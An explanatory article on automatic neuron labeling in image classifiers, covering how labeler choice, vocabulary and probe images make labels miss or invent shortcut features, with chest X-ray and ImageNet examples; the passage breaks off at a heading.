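# How labeler bias and limited probe images lead neuron labels to miss or invent model errors

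## How does a neuron label become a diagnosis of a model's error?

Neuron labeling attaches a word or short phrase to a single unit of a neural network to describe the inputs that the unit responds to. An image classifier passes each image through a series of layers, each containing many of these units, or neurons. For each image, a neuron outputs a number, its activation, which is high when the image contains what the neuron learned to respond to in training. In convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, researchers label channels. A channel is a filter that sweeps over the whole image and outputs an activation map, with one value per region. Labeling software often averages this map into one number per image. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, has thousands of channels, too many to inspect by hand. The automatic tool in *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labeled all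 the neurons in five of ResNet-50's layers in four minutes.

People want these labels because they can't tell from a model's accuracy on test images how it gets its answers. A classifier may rely on a shortcut feature, which predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't part of what the class means. For example, a classifier that identifies waterbirds by the water behind them does well until it is given a waterbird on land. If every neuron had a trustworthy label, an auditor could read the labels of the neurons behind a prediction and find the one that detects a shortcut feature.

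Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a hypothetical case of a misleading label. A model predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the explanation of its decision points to a neuron labeled "lung opacity", a cloudy area in the lung that doctors look for. The neuron actually responds to hospital-specific markings. A clinician who reads the label will conclude that the model's prediction is based on the lungs.

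The case is invented, but networks can detect where an X-ray was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the images from the US National Institutes of Health.

### The labeling recipe

Most labeling methods fit one formula, which Yan and colleagues write out. Take a neuron and write $f(x)$ for its activation on an image $x$. Show the network a set of images, the probe dataset $D_{\text{probe}}$, and record $f(x)$ for each of them. Then take a vocabulary $C$, the set of concepts from which the method may choose a label. Something has to decide, for every concept $c$ in the vocabulary and every probe image, whether the image contains the concept. That something is the labeler, and its verdict $c(x)$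 is a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The label is the concept whose verdicts line up best with the activations:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \mathrm{sim}(f, c; D_{\text{probe}})$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is some measure of similarity. The formula returns a label even when nothing in the vocabulary matches well, unless the method requires a minimum score.

Yan and colleagues describe neuron labeling as roughly machine learning in reverse. Training starts from a human concept and searches for a network that reproduces it on sample images, whereas labeling starts from a piece of the network and searches for the concept. In both cases, a match on the sample images can fail on other images.

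Methods differ in their choice of $\mathrm{sim}$, and two measures recur. Intersection over union (IoU) treats the neuron as active when its activation is above some threshold. It divides the number of images where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of the two holds. (Some methods count pixels instead of images.) *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on both dogs and the cat. The label "dog" fits two of those three images and none of the others, so its IoU is 2/3, or 0.67.

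AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose the activations on the six images, in the order above, are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For "dog", two images have the concept and four don't, which makes eight pairs. The first dog's activation is higher than those of all four other animals. The second dog's, at 0.7, is higher than those of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo but lower than the cat's. The dog has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUC is about 0.88.

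| Candidate label | IoU | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | undefined, since every image shows an animal |

Both measures correctly pick "pet". But "cat" describes this neuron poorly, and AUC scores that label much higher than IoU does. The gap grows when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron is active on ten of 1,000 images, and a label covers only five of those ten. The label's IoU is 0.5, but its AUC stays above 0.99 because the five images it misses are a small fraction of the 995 that count as not having the concept.

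Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this weakness on real neurons by randomly deleting half of the correct concept's labels, which should lower any sensible score. IoU fell for about 94% of the neurons, but AUC as defined here (their "inverse AUC") fell for only about 53%. So a label can have a high AUC even if it names only a small part of what the neuron responds to.

The verdicts $c(x)$ come from one of three families of labeler:

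- Human annotators mark which concepts appear in each image or each pixel, as in Network Dissection, the 2017 method that pioneered automatic labeling.
- CLIP-type models, which learn from pairs of images and captions to place pictures and text in one shared space, score how close each image lies to each word; CLIP-Dissect uses them.
- Captioning and language models either describe a neuron's top-activating images (the probe images on which it responds most strongly), as the captioning system MILAN does, or propose labels and revise them after seeing how the neuron reacts, as Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) do in *LINE*.

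With a captioning or language model, there may be no fixed list $C$, in which case the vocabulary is whatever the model tends to write.

Giving each neuron one label assumes that it responds to one concept, which is often false. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and Oikarinen and colleagues note that a popular way to model it is as an OR of those concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 50 X-rays with lung opacity and on 50 different ones with a hospital marking, and neither feature occurs anywhere else in the probe dataset. Both labels then have an IoU of exactly 0.5. Adding or removing a few images of either kind would determine whether the auditor reads "lung opacity" or "hospital marking", though each label describes only about half of the images that activate the neuron.

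### From label to diagnosis

Even a correct label diagnoses nothing by itself. Getting from "this neuron responds to hospital markings" to "the model makes mistakes because of hospital markings" takes a chain of four claims:

1. The label is right: the neuron does respond to the named feature.
2. The named feature is a shortcut for the class in question.
3. The neuron influences the prediction.
4. That influence explains the errors that people have observed.

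Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, followed much of this chain for a version of ResNet-50 and the class "ox". Some of the neurons relevant to that class matched none of the concepts on a prepared list. When the researchers looked at the images that activated these neurons, they found neurons for "Indian person", "palm tree" and "watermark". All are obvious shortcuts, since the dataset's photographs of oxen include farmers ploughing fields and palm trees in the background. Relevance scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, showed that the model used such features when it predicted "ox".

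Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures that contained the shortcut features but no ox, and compared the model's "ox" scores on them with its scores on real photographs of oxen. When the pictures contained only a person, a palm tree or a cart, the scores separated the two sets almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three in one picture, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five guesses for more than half of the pictures. These results suggest that a palm tree has very little effect on its own, though an auditor who relied only on the relevance scores might have concluded that palm trees make the model predict "ox". The test shows that the error can be provoked, but not how many of the model's mistakes on ordinary photographs have this cause.

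Dreyer and colleagues trace "Indian person" to neuron 179 in the network's third layer, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe that neuron as encoding long-furred animals on green grass. The two descriptions could mean that the neuron is polysemantic, responding to unrelated concepts, or that one of the neuron numbers is wrong. Which concept the neuron encodes matters to someone auditing the "ox" class, because long fur is a fair reason to predict an ox and the farmer's nationality is not.

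Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the data as well as on the feature, as research on chest X-rays shows. In the images that Zech and colleagues collected, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC here grades a whole model. It is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it.) When the researchers drew training data in which both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the hospital no longer predicted pneumonia, and a model trained on that data did not do significantly worse at a third hospital system. A neuron that detects hospital markings would be a liability in a model trained on the original mixture but probably harmless in one trained on the balanced data.

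A label can also be too vague to show whether a model is making an error. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that "wiring" was among the top concepts a model used to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. Researchers had to look at the top-activating images to see that the wires belonged to pacemakers and heart monitors, which doctors attach to people they already suspect are ill.

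A network may encode a feature without using it, so finding the feature in the activations doesn't show that it influences predictions. Changing the feature and measuring the effect gives more convincing evidence. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) swapped the small left-or-right markers on X-rays between images of patients with and without COVID-19. The models' predictions shifted towards the group that the new marker came from, by significantly more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. This shows that the models used the markers. A diagnosis that starts from a neuron label also requires evidence of which neurons were responsible, which this experiment doesn't provide.

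If the checks stopped early, I would expect most diagnoses to be weakest at the step from a neuron's influence to the model's errors. The X-ray results are mixed enough to justify caution.

 

DeGrave and colleagues' models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Neither simpler networks nor a different way of labeling the patients closed the gap, which suggests that shortcuts were the cause. But the researchers also found that some shortcuts, such as how a patient is positioned, also work at other hospitals, so a model can rely on them without a drop in accuracy that would reveal it.

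The size of the effect also varies between models. Chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung, are a well-known shortcut for detecting that condition. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For a classifier built on MedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images, they measured 0.840 and 0.812 on the same collection of X-rays. These figures also depend on a labeler, because a second network labeled the healthy patients' images as containing a drain or not. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found drains in three that were labeled "no drain".

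### Missed and spurious diagnoses

An audit based on neuron labels can produce a missed diagnosis or a spurious one. In a missed diagnosis, the model relies on a shortcut feature that the labels do not show. In the X-ray hypothetical, for example, the model uses hospital markings, but the neuron is labeled "lung opacity", so the clinician does not notice the problem. In a spurious diagnosis, the labels indicate that the model relies on a shortcut feature when it does not. If the neuron instead responds to lung opacity but is labeled "hospital marking", a developer may remove a neuron that was working correctly. A correct label can also lead to a spurious diagnosis if the neuron has no real influence on the prediction.

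Spurious diagnoses are probably easier to correct than missed ones. Someone who suspects that a model relies on hospital markings can swap the markings and see whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Nobody has a reason to run that test if the diagnosis missed the markings.

In this formula, a wrong label can come from the labeler, the probe dataset or the vocabulary. The labeler supplies $c(x)$. If it cannot make out small print, $c(x)$ for "hospital marking" stays near 0 even on images that have one, and a wrong label scores higher than the right one. The probe dataset determines the images on which $f$ and $c$ are compared. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron for cartons that is labeled "cat" because cats like to sit in cartons. If every carton in the probe images held a cat, and no cat appeared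 outside one, $c(x)$ would be identical for the two words on every image, and no choice of $\mathrm{sim}$ could separate them. The label must also come from the vocabulary $C$, so if "hospital marking" is not in it, the method has to return another word or none, however good the images and the labeler are.

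## What happens when the right concept is not in the vocabulary?

If the right word is missing from the vocabulary, a labeling method can leave the neuron unlabeled or give it the closest available word. Network Dissection, which uses a fixed list of annotated concepts, produces both outcomes.

### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, wanted to compare networks by counting how many human concepts their neurons detect. Their method scores each neuron on how well its active regions match the outline of a concept in the annotated pictures. For a neuron $k$, the steps are:

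1. Show the network every image in the probe dataset and record the neuron's activation map for each one.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting every position in every map.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image and mark the pixels where the activation reaches $T_k$. The marked region is the neuron's mask, $M_k(x)$.
4. For each concept $c$, compare the mask with $L_c(x)$, the region that shows the concept according to the annotations. Add up the results over the images to get a single IoU:

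$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Choose the concept with the highest IoU. The neuron counts as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

A cut-off of 0.04 sounds very low, but the 0.5% threshold limits how high the IoU can go. The neuron's mask covers about 0.5% of the total image area, whatever the size of the concept. If trees cover 10% of that area, a neuron that only ever fires on trees has an IoU of at most 0.5/10, or 0.05. Small, rare concepts run into the opposite problem. Suppose a logo fills 1% of the picture in 100 images out of 60,000. Even if the neuron's mask covers every one of those logos, nearly all of the mask lies elsewhere, and the IoU is about 0.003. The neuron would fail the cut-off for "logo" even with "logo" on the list. (These limits are approximate, because the sums include only images with some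 annotation in the concept's category.)

Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many neurons count as detectors but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That is good enough for comparing networks, but someone auditing a single neuron may find that it has a label at one cut-off and none at another.

### What Broden contains

The images and the vocabulary both come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau and colleagues assembled it from five collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. (Counting the two Pascal collections as one makes four.) *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) puts its size at over 60,000 images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up on the method, counts 1,197 concepts. They fall into six categories:

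| Category | Average images per concept | Number of concepts | Where the annotations come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Color | 59,250 | 11 | Software |

The categories add up to 1,376, probably because some words, such as "skyscraper", count as both a scene and an object.

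More than one group chose these concepts. According to Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, one expert annotated the images in the ADE part and added a new name to a dictionary whenever a new kind of object turned up. Bau and colleagues then merged synonyms across the collections, excluded 29 overly general synonyms (such as "machine" for "car"), and kept only concepts with at least ten images. They also ignored words for position, so "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg". The resulting list covers what people needed to name to describe everyday photographs, and nobody compiled it with a classifier's possible shortcuts in mind.

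Some shortcuts are in the vocabulary. "Water", "grass", "snow" and "person" are all Broden concepts, so the water behind a waterbird would have a name. Shortcuts that depend on position are less likely to have one, because Bau and colleagues removed positional distinctions from the list. For example, DeGrave and colleagues identified how a patient is positioned in an X-ray as a shortcut, and this has no obvious counterpart on a list like Broden's.

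It is harder to tell whether the vocabulary covers watermarks and image borders. All six categories describe what a photograph shows, and none is meant for features added afterwards, but an individual word may still cover one. A list of object names on Hugging Face that appears to come from ADE includes "text", and an annotator could have marked a watermark as text. Medical markings are a clearer gap, because none of the five collections consists of medical images. Even if a general word like "text" fitted a hospital's marking, the probe images would contain no X-rays on which to test it.

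### No label, or the nearest one

MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind Network Dissection, has published the method's results for a layer of 256 neurons. Of these, 102 reach the cut-off, and they cover 64 concepts. The best match is a neuron for "car", with an IoU of 0.19. The other 154 neurons fall short, but the results page still shows the top-scoring concept for each, such as "wrestling ring-indoor" and "sofa", both with an IoU of 0.01. Without the cut-off, every neuron in the layer would have a label, and more than half of the labels would be very weak matches.

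The labels above the cut-off also need to be read with care. Textures account for 35 of the 102, including "paisley", "swirly" and "cobwebbed". The network may detect cobwebs, but it seems at least as likely that some of these words are the closest available names for patterns that have no everyday name.

Bau and colleagues provide better evidence from human raters. In an AlexNet network trained to recognize places, they selected the neurons for which raters agreed with a human-written description. The raters then saw 15 image patches that activated each neuron and judged whether Network Dissection's label described most of them. They accepted the label for 71% of the neurons in the fifth layer and 37% in the first. A second group of raters accepted the human descriptions for 91% and 82%, respectively. Bau and colleagues attribute the low score in the first layer to the vocabulary, whose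 colors and textures match good descriptions for only a minority of the neurons there. People could describe these neurons, so the low score doesn't mean that the neurons were meaningless.

Even when the vocabulary contains a suitable word, the images that activate a neuron may not be annotated with it. For one neuron in the fourth layer, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection chose "crosswalk", although the vocabulary included similar words such as "lined" and "striped". Broden's textures come from a separate collection of photographs, each with a texture label for the whole picture. Street scenes have no texture annotation, so the stripes on a crosswalk can't count in favor of "striped". This could explain the choice, though Bau and colleagues don't say so.

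A crosswalk is a good reason to classify a picture as a street. But if the neuron responds to any horizontal lines, window blinds could also push the model towards "street", and an auditor who relied on the label "crosswalk" would miss this.

A missing label is probably safer than a wrong one, because the auditor can see which neurons to inspect. Dreyer and colleagues found the "palm tree" and "watermark" neurons behind the class "ox" this way. They would have had no reason to look at the images for a neuron labeled with the nearest available word.

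### Changing the list and the images separately

Testing how much the vocabulary matters is hard with Network Dissection, because someone has to annotate each new concept pixel by pixel. CLIP-Dissect needs no annotations, so users can change the vocabulary and keep the same images. Oikarinen and Weng did this in 2022 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

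They labeled the network's output neurons, each of which gives the score for one class, so the class name can serve as the correct label. To measure how close each label was in meaning to the class name, they turned both into vectors with a text encoder and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical names. They used two encoders, CLIP's and a general-purpose one called mpnet.

| Method | Probe images | Vocabulary | Similarity (CLIP) | Similarity (mpnet) |
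|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | ImageNet validation | none | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | Broden | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 3,000 common words | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 10,000 common words | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 20,000 common words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
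| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | ImageNet class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 training | 20,000 common words | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation and Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The choice of words has a much larger effect than their number. On the mpnet measure, the 3,000 most common English words do no better than Broden's 1,197 concepts. Going from 3,000 words to 20,000 raises the similarity from 0.42 to 0.53, while switching to 1,000 class names raises it to 0.97. Common words may do worse partly because they are single words, while some ImageNet classes have two-word names such as "pool table" and "parallel bars".

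The 0.97 figure is a best case because the list included every correct answer. Nobody has such a list for the hidden neurons of a model whose shortcuts are still unknown.

The images matter as well. With the 20,000 words fixed, similarity is 0.37 on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, 0.39 on Broden and 0.53 on ImageNet's own validation images. Adding Broden to the ImageNet images brings no improvement. In the code that Oikarinen and Weng published, a notebook reports how often the method finds exactly the right name for 1,000 output neurons when the ImageNet class names are the vocabulary. It does so for 95.5% of them with ImageNet images but only 70.7% with Broden's. Even with the right word available for every neuron, more than a quarter of the labels were wrong when the images came from elsewhere. (For 90% of the neurons, though, the right name was among the top five.)

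In a second experiment, Oikarinen and Weng labeled the output neurons of ResNet-18, a smaller network trained to recognize 365 kinds of places. Although Broden was built largely from pictures of scenes, only 267 of the 365 class names were directly on its list, so an exactly correct label was impossible for the other 98, or 27%. Even when the class name was on the list, Network Dissection chose it only 44% of the time, and CLIP-Dissect, with the same images and vocabulary, 58%.

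### Can output neurons stand in for hidden ones?

Output neurons are convenient for testing a labeling method because the correct label is known. If a method can't name the "sea lion" neuron from pictures that include sea lions, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a hidden neuron. Success on output neurons is weaker evidence about hidden ones, because training pushes each output neuron towards one concept that already has a name, while a hidden neuron has no such target and may respond to several unrelated things or to a pattern that would take a whole sentence to describe.

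The test also assumes that an output neuron responds to its class, which is what an audit is supposed to find out. The "ox" neuron often responded to Dreyer and colleagues' pictures of a person, a palm tree and a cart, even though they contained no ox. If a labeling method had called that neuron "farming", it would have scored lower on the test, although "farming" might have been more useful to the auditor. A score of 0.97 therefore measures how well a method recovers the name that the network's designers intended.

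For other neurons, researchers usually have to compare the label with the images. Oikarinen and Weng did this for 500 randomly chosen neurons and judged the CLIP-Dissect description a good match for 65.5% of them. They also found that CLIP-Dissect sometimes gives low-level neurons a higher-level label than the evidence warrants. This might be partly because a list of common English words has far more names for things than for arrangements of edges.

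### Combining the words on the list

One remedy is to combine the available concepts into longer labels. According to Oikarinen and Weng, Mu and Andreas's Compositional Explanations (2020) extends Network Dissection to logical combinations of Broden's concepts. In the six-animal example from the previous section, "dog" has an IoU of 0.67. If "pet" weren't on the list, "dog OR cat" would cover the same three images and reach an IoU of 1.

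Combinations of concepts also work well for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. "Lung opacity OR hospital marking" would completely describe the X-ray neuron that responds to both, so an auditor would see the legitimate feature and the shortcut.

A formula can only combine concepts that are already on the list. It can sometimes approximate a missing concept, as "text AND lung" might for a hospital marking, but no combination of furniture and animals will describe a watermark. The search is also slow. Broden's 1,197 concepts make about 716,000 pairs for OR alone, and Oikarinen and Weng say Mu and Andreas's method is at least 200 times slower than theirs. With so many candidates, some will fit a neuron by chance.

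INVERT, published by Bykov and colleagues in 2024, also combines concepts, but looks for the combination with the highest AUC. It needs images with several annotations each, and the user sets how many concepts a label may contain. When Zaigrajew and colleagues compared it with LINE, they set the number to one, the setting suggested in INVERT's paper. INVERT then picks a single concept from the list like the other methods, so such comparisons provide little evidence about whether combinations help.

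Labels can also combine words freely. Oikarinen and Weng show that CLIP-Dissect can produce compositional labels from its open word list. Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's three best concepts for each neuron with "and", and report consistently better scores than for single labels. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the correlation between the neurons' activations and how well each image matched the label rose from 0.057 to 0.097. They still kept single labels as their main method, because the combined ones could be overly complicated or consist of synonyms. "Dumbbell and barbell and weightlifting" would give an auditor hardly more information than "weightlifting". Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that later work could apply proper composition methods, such as INVERT or a 2026 method by La Rosa and Gilpin, to LINE's candidates.

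### Letting a language model propose the words

LINE takes a different approach. It starts from a list, but a language model can add to it while the search is running. Zaigrajew and colleagues begin with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and measure how strongly the neuron responds to 50 photographs of each class. The five highest-scoring names and five random ones go onto a scoreboard. Then the loop runs as follows:

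1. A language model (Llama 3.1 8B) reads the concepts on the scoreboard and their scores, and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. An image generator (Stable Diffusion XL) makes five pictures of the concept, varying the lighting and the camera angle.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the neuron's average activation becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept and its score go onto the scoreboard, and the next round begins.

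After ten rounds, the language model is given the top three concepts and proposes one that summarizes them. The concept with the highest score becomes the label. The ten starting names are also scored using generated pictures, so that their scores are comparable with the rest.

In the labeling formula, the image generator takes the labeler's place. A labeler decides whether an existing image contains a concept, while LINE requests an image of the concept and assumes that the image contains it. The language model receives only words and numbers, not images.

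Zaigrajew and colleagues trace the whole process for neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 trained on places. At the start, "pool table" scored highest at 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. An auditor restricted to the ImageNet class names would have labeled the neuron "pool table". In the second round, the language model proposed "flat surface", which scored 0.11. In the third, it proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, the highest score of any label. "Iron" scored 0.23, and the final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

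"Weightlifting" is clearly a better label, but it doesn't explain why pictures of pool tables activated the neuron more strongly than pictures of dumbbells did. The neuron might respond to recreation rooms in general, or it might be polysemantic. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop focused on the highest-scoring path and neglected other features that could also activate the neuron. Three of the ten rounds were also wasted because the language model proposed concepts already on the scoreboard.

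### How new are LINE's new concepts?

The language model supplied the winning label for 25% of the neurons on average, and for 44% in the most favorable case. Zaigrajew and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed vocabularies miss good labels. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a new label.

A label counts as new if the language model proposed it and it wasn't one of the starting names, which are ImageNet's 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. Many of the new labels, such as "weightlifting", might already be among the 20,000 common words that CLIP-Dissect uses. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of neurons detect something that every existing list leaves out.

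The comparison also slightly favors new labels. Only ten of the 1,000 class names are tested on generated pictures, while the language model makes eleven attempts to find a label that scores higher. Each score is an average over five pictures, so a few new labels may score higher by chance. The share of new labels also depends on how long the search runs. When Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, the search kept finding better labels until about round 15.

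Zaigrajew and colleagues ran a more demanding check by comparing LINE's final labels with the best of its starting names on ordinary photographs. They used a CLIP-type model to judge how well each photograph matched a label. Over six networks, the average correlation between these judgments and the neurons' activations was 0.045 for the starting names and 0.047 for the final labels. The starting names did better in three of the six. The improvement was largest, at about 0.01, in the two networks trained on places, where a list of objects is likely to be least suitable. The correlations and the differences between them are small, so they are weak evidence that the final labels are better. The final labels do clearly better on generated pictures, but the loop also uses generated pictures to choose them.

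### Can the loop find a shortcut that is far from the list?

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on features that an auditor would want to find. They followed the procedure of Salient ImageNet, a 2022 benchmark by Singla and Feizi that separates the core features of a class from bias features, which only correlate with it. For example, they took the top five bias features for the class "bathing cap" in a version of ResNet-50 and generated pictures for each. They compared the results with those of DiffExplainer and DEXTER, which optimize the image generator's prompt to activate a neuron as strongly as possible.

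LINE's pictures activated the neurons more strongly than DEXTER's on average, but often less strongly than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that methods like DiffExplainer get high activations partly from visual noise that people can't interpret, which seems plausible. But the test measures how strongly the pictures activate a neuron, so a label could do well on it without naming the shortcut correctly.

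LINE did poorly on some features, including one the researchers call "graduation attire". They attribute this to the starting list, because the entries that reached the scoreboard were unrelated to the feature, and add that the neuron was hard to describe. The second reason may matter more, since ImageNet's classes include "academic gown" and "mortarboard", and both should have scored near the top if the neuron simply responded to graduation clothes. CLIP-Dissect, with its 20,000 words, labeled a neuron in another ResNet-50 "graduating", so a long fixed list can sometimes supply a word that a short list and a language model miss.

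Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that LINE may not work well in specialized fields such as medical and satellite imaging, where good text and image generators may not exist. To find the hospital markings in the pneumonia example, LINE would need a language model that proposes them and an image generator that can draw a realistic chest X-ray with one particular hospital's markings.

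## How much does the label depend on the probe images?

CLIP-Dissect's labels for output neurons got worse when Oikarinen and Weng switched to probe images unlike the network's training data. A hidden neuron has no known correct label, but researchers can label it with two different sets of probe images and check whether the labels agree.

### One network, two sets of images

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares the labels that Network Dissection produces with two sets of probe images, the 19,733 images of ADE20k and 10,103 images from Pascal, both parts of Broden. The labels are for the last hidden layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scenes.

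For 123 neurons, both sets of images produced a label above the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 60 of these neurons got very different labels. (The supplement to their paper, which lists all 123, puts the number at 69.) Some examples:

| Neuron | Label with ADE20k | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU | Counted as similar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.08 | potted plant | 0.19 | yes |
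| 318 | computer | 0.08 | tv | 0.25 | yes |
| 435 | runway | 0.07 | airplane | 0.19 | yes |
| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 | no |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 | no |
| 446 | pool table | 0.19 | tv | 0.09 | no |

The count depends on which labels are treated as similar. Runways and airplanes appear together in most photographs, but someone auditing how a network recognizes runways would care which of the two a neuron detects, because recognizing runways by their airplanes would be a shortcut.

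In the full list, seven neurons are labeled "pool table" when the probe images come from ADE20k. With Pascal images, the same neurons are labeled "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "tv". A network that recognizes rooms could plausibly have one neuron for pool tables, but seven is harder to believe, especially as none of them keeps a similar label with Pascal.

The two collections also differ in which concepts their annotators marked, so some of the disagreement comes from the vocabulary, as with ADE20k's "autobus" and Pascal's "bus". But the CLIP-Dissect results show that the probe images affect the label even when the vocabulary stays the same.

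### Why the label changes

The label depends on the probe images partly because Network Dissection recalculates its activation threshold for each probe dataset. If a neuron responds most strongly to horses and the dataset contains almost none, the threshold drops until the neuron's mask covers 0.5% of the image area. The method then labels the neuron after whatever the mask covers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the differences come from the make-up of the two datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The gap is small for chairs (13.5% against 16.7%). Images of the same type of scene also differ between the datasets. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

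A neuron's label can change with how often each concept appears in the probe images, even if the neuron and the labeler stay the same. For example, a neuron might be active on every image with a dog or a pool table, and on no others. Suppose no image contains both. In a set of 10,000 images with dogs in 12% and pool tables in 0.1%, the IoU for "dog" is 1,200/1,210, or 0.99. In a set of 10,000 with dogs in 0.5% and pool tables in 1%, "pool table" has the higher IoU, at 0.67 against 0.33 for "dog".

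### Are these neurons just polysemantic?

If neuron 239 responds to both horses and pool tables, the two labels don't contradict each other, because each dataset revealed a different part of the neuron's behavior. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this objection by checking how well each neuron matched the label from the other dataset. Of the 69 neurons with very different labels, only seven reached the 0.04 cut-off for both concepts. The researchers conclude that polysemantic neurons don't explain the result.

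A rare concept can fail this check however well the neuron detects it. To pass, a concept has to cover at least 0.02% of the total image area (the 0.04 cut-off times the 0.5% that the neuron's mask covers). If a horse fills a tenth of each picture it appears in, horses have to appear in about 40 of ADE20k's 19,733 images before even a perfect horse detector could pass. Broden keeps any concept with ten images, so it can include concepts that are too rare to pass. Some of the 62 neurons that failed the check could therefore still be polysemantic.

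Whether the neuron is polysemantic matters less to an auditor than to a theorist. Either it is, and each label leaves out half of what it responds to, or at least one of the labels is wrong. Someone who used a single probe dataset would have no sign of either problem.

### Explaining a whole class

The choice of probe images can also make a model seem to rely on a feature when it doesn't. In another experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried to predict the network's output for each image directly from the concepts that annotators had marked in it, without using neurons. They explained each class by the concepts with the largest weights. For "corn field", these were field, plant, sky and streetlight when the images came from ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard when they came from Pascal.

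The method finds correlations, and dogs are 24 times as common in Pascal as in ADE20k, so they have far more chances to produce one in Pascal. An auditor who saw only the Pascal result might overlook this and conclude that the network relies on dogs to recognize corn fields.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the network's behavior each dataset could explain at best. They kept the network's internal features but replaced its final layer with one trained on the probe images to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained network agreed with the original on 63.7% of predictions for Pascal and 75.7% for ADE20k. For a classifier of bird species, where the probe images came from the same collection as the training images, agreement reached 89.3%. An explanation based on a few annotated concepts uses less information than the full set of features, so it should do worse than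 these figures. Pascal has only about half as many images as ADE20k, which might account for some of the difference between their results.

They advise choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data, but add that this is hard because few large datasets have concept annotations. They tested each method in only one setting, so the figure of 60 neurons out of 123 may not hold for other networks.

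### Concept vectors

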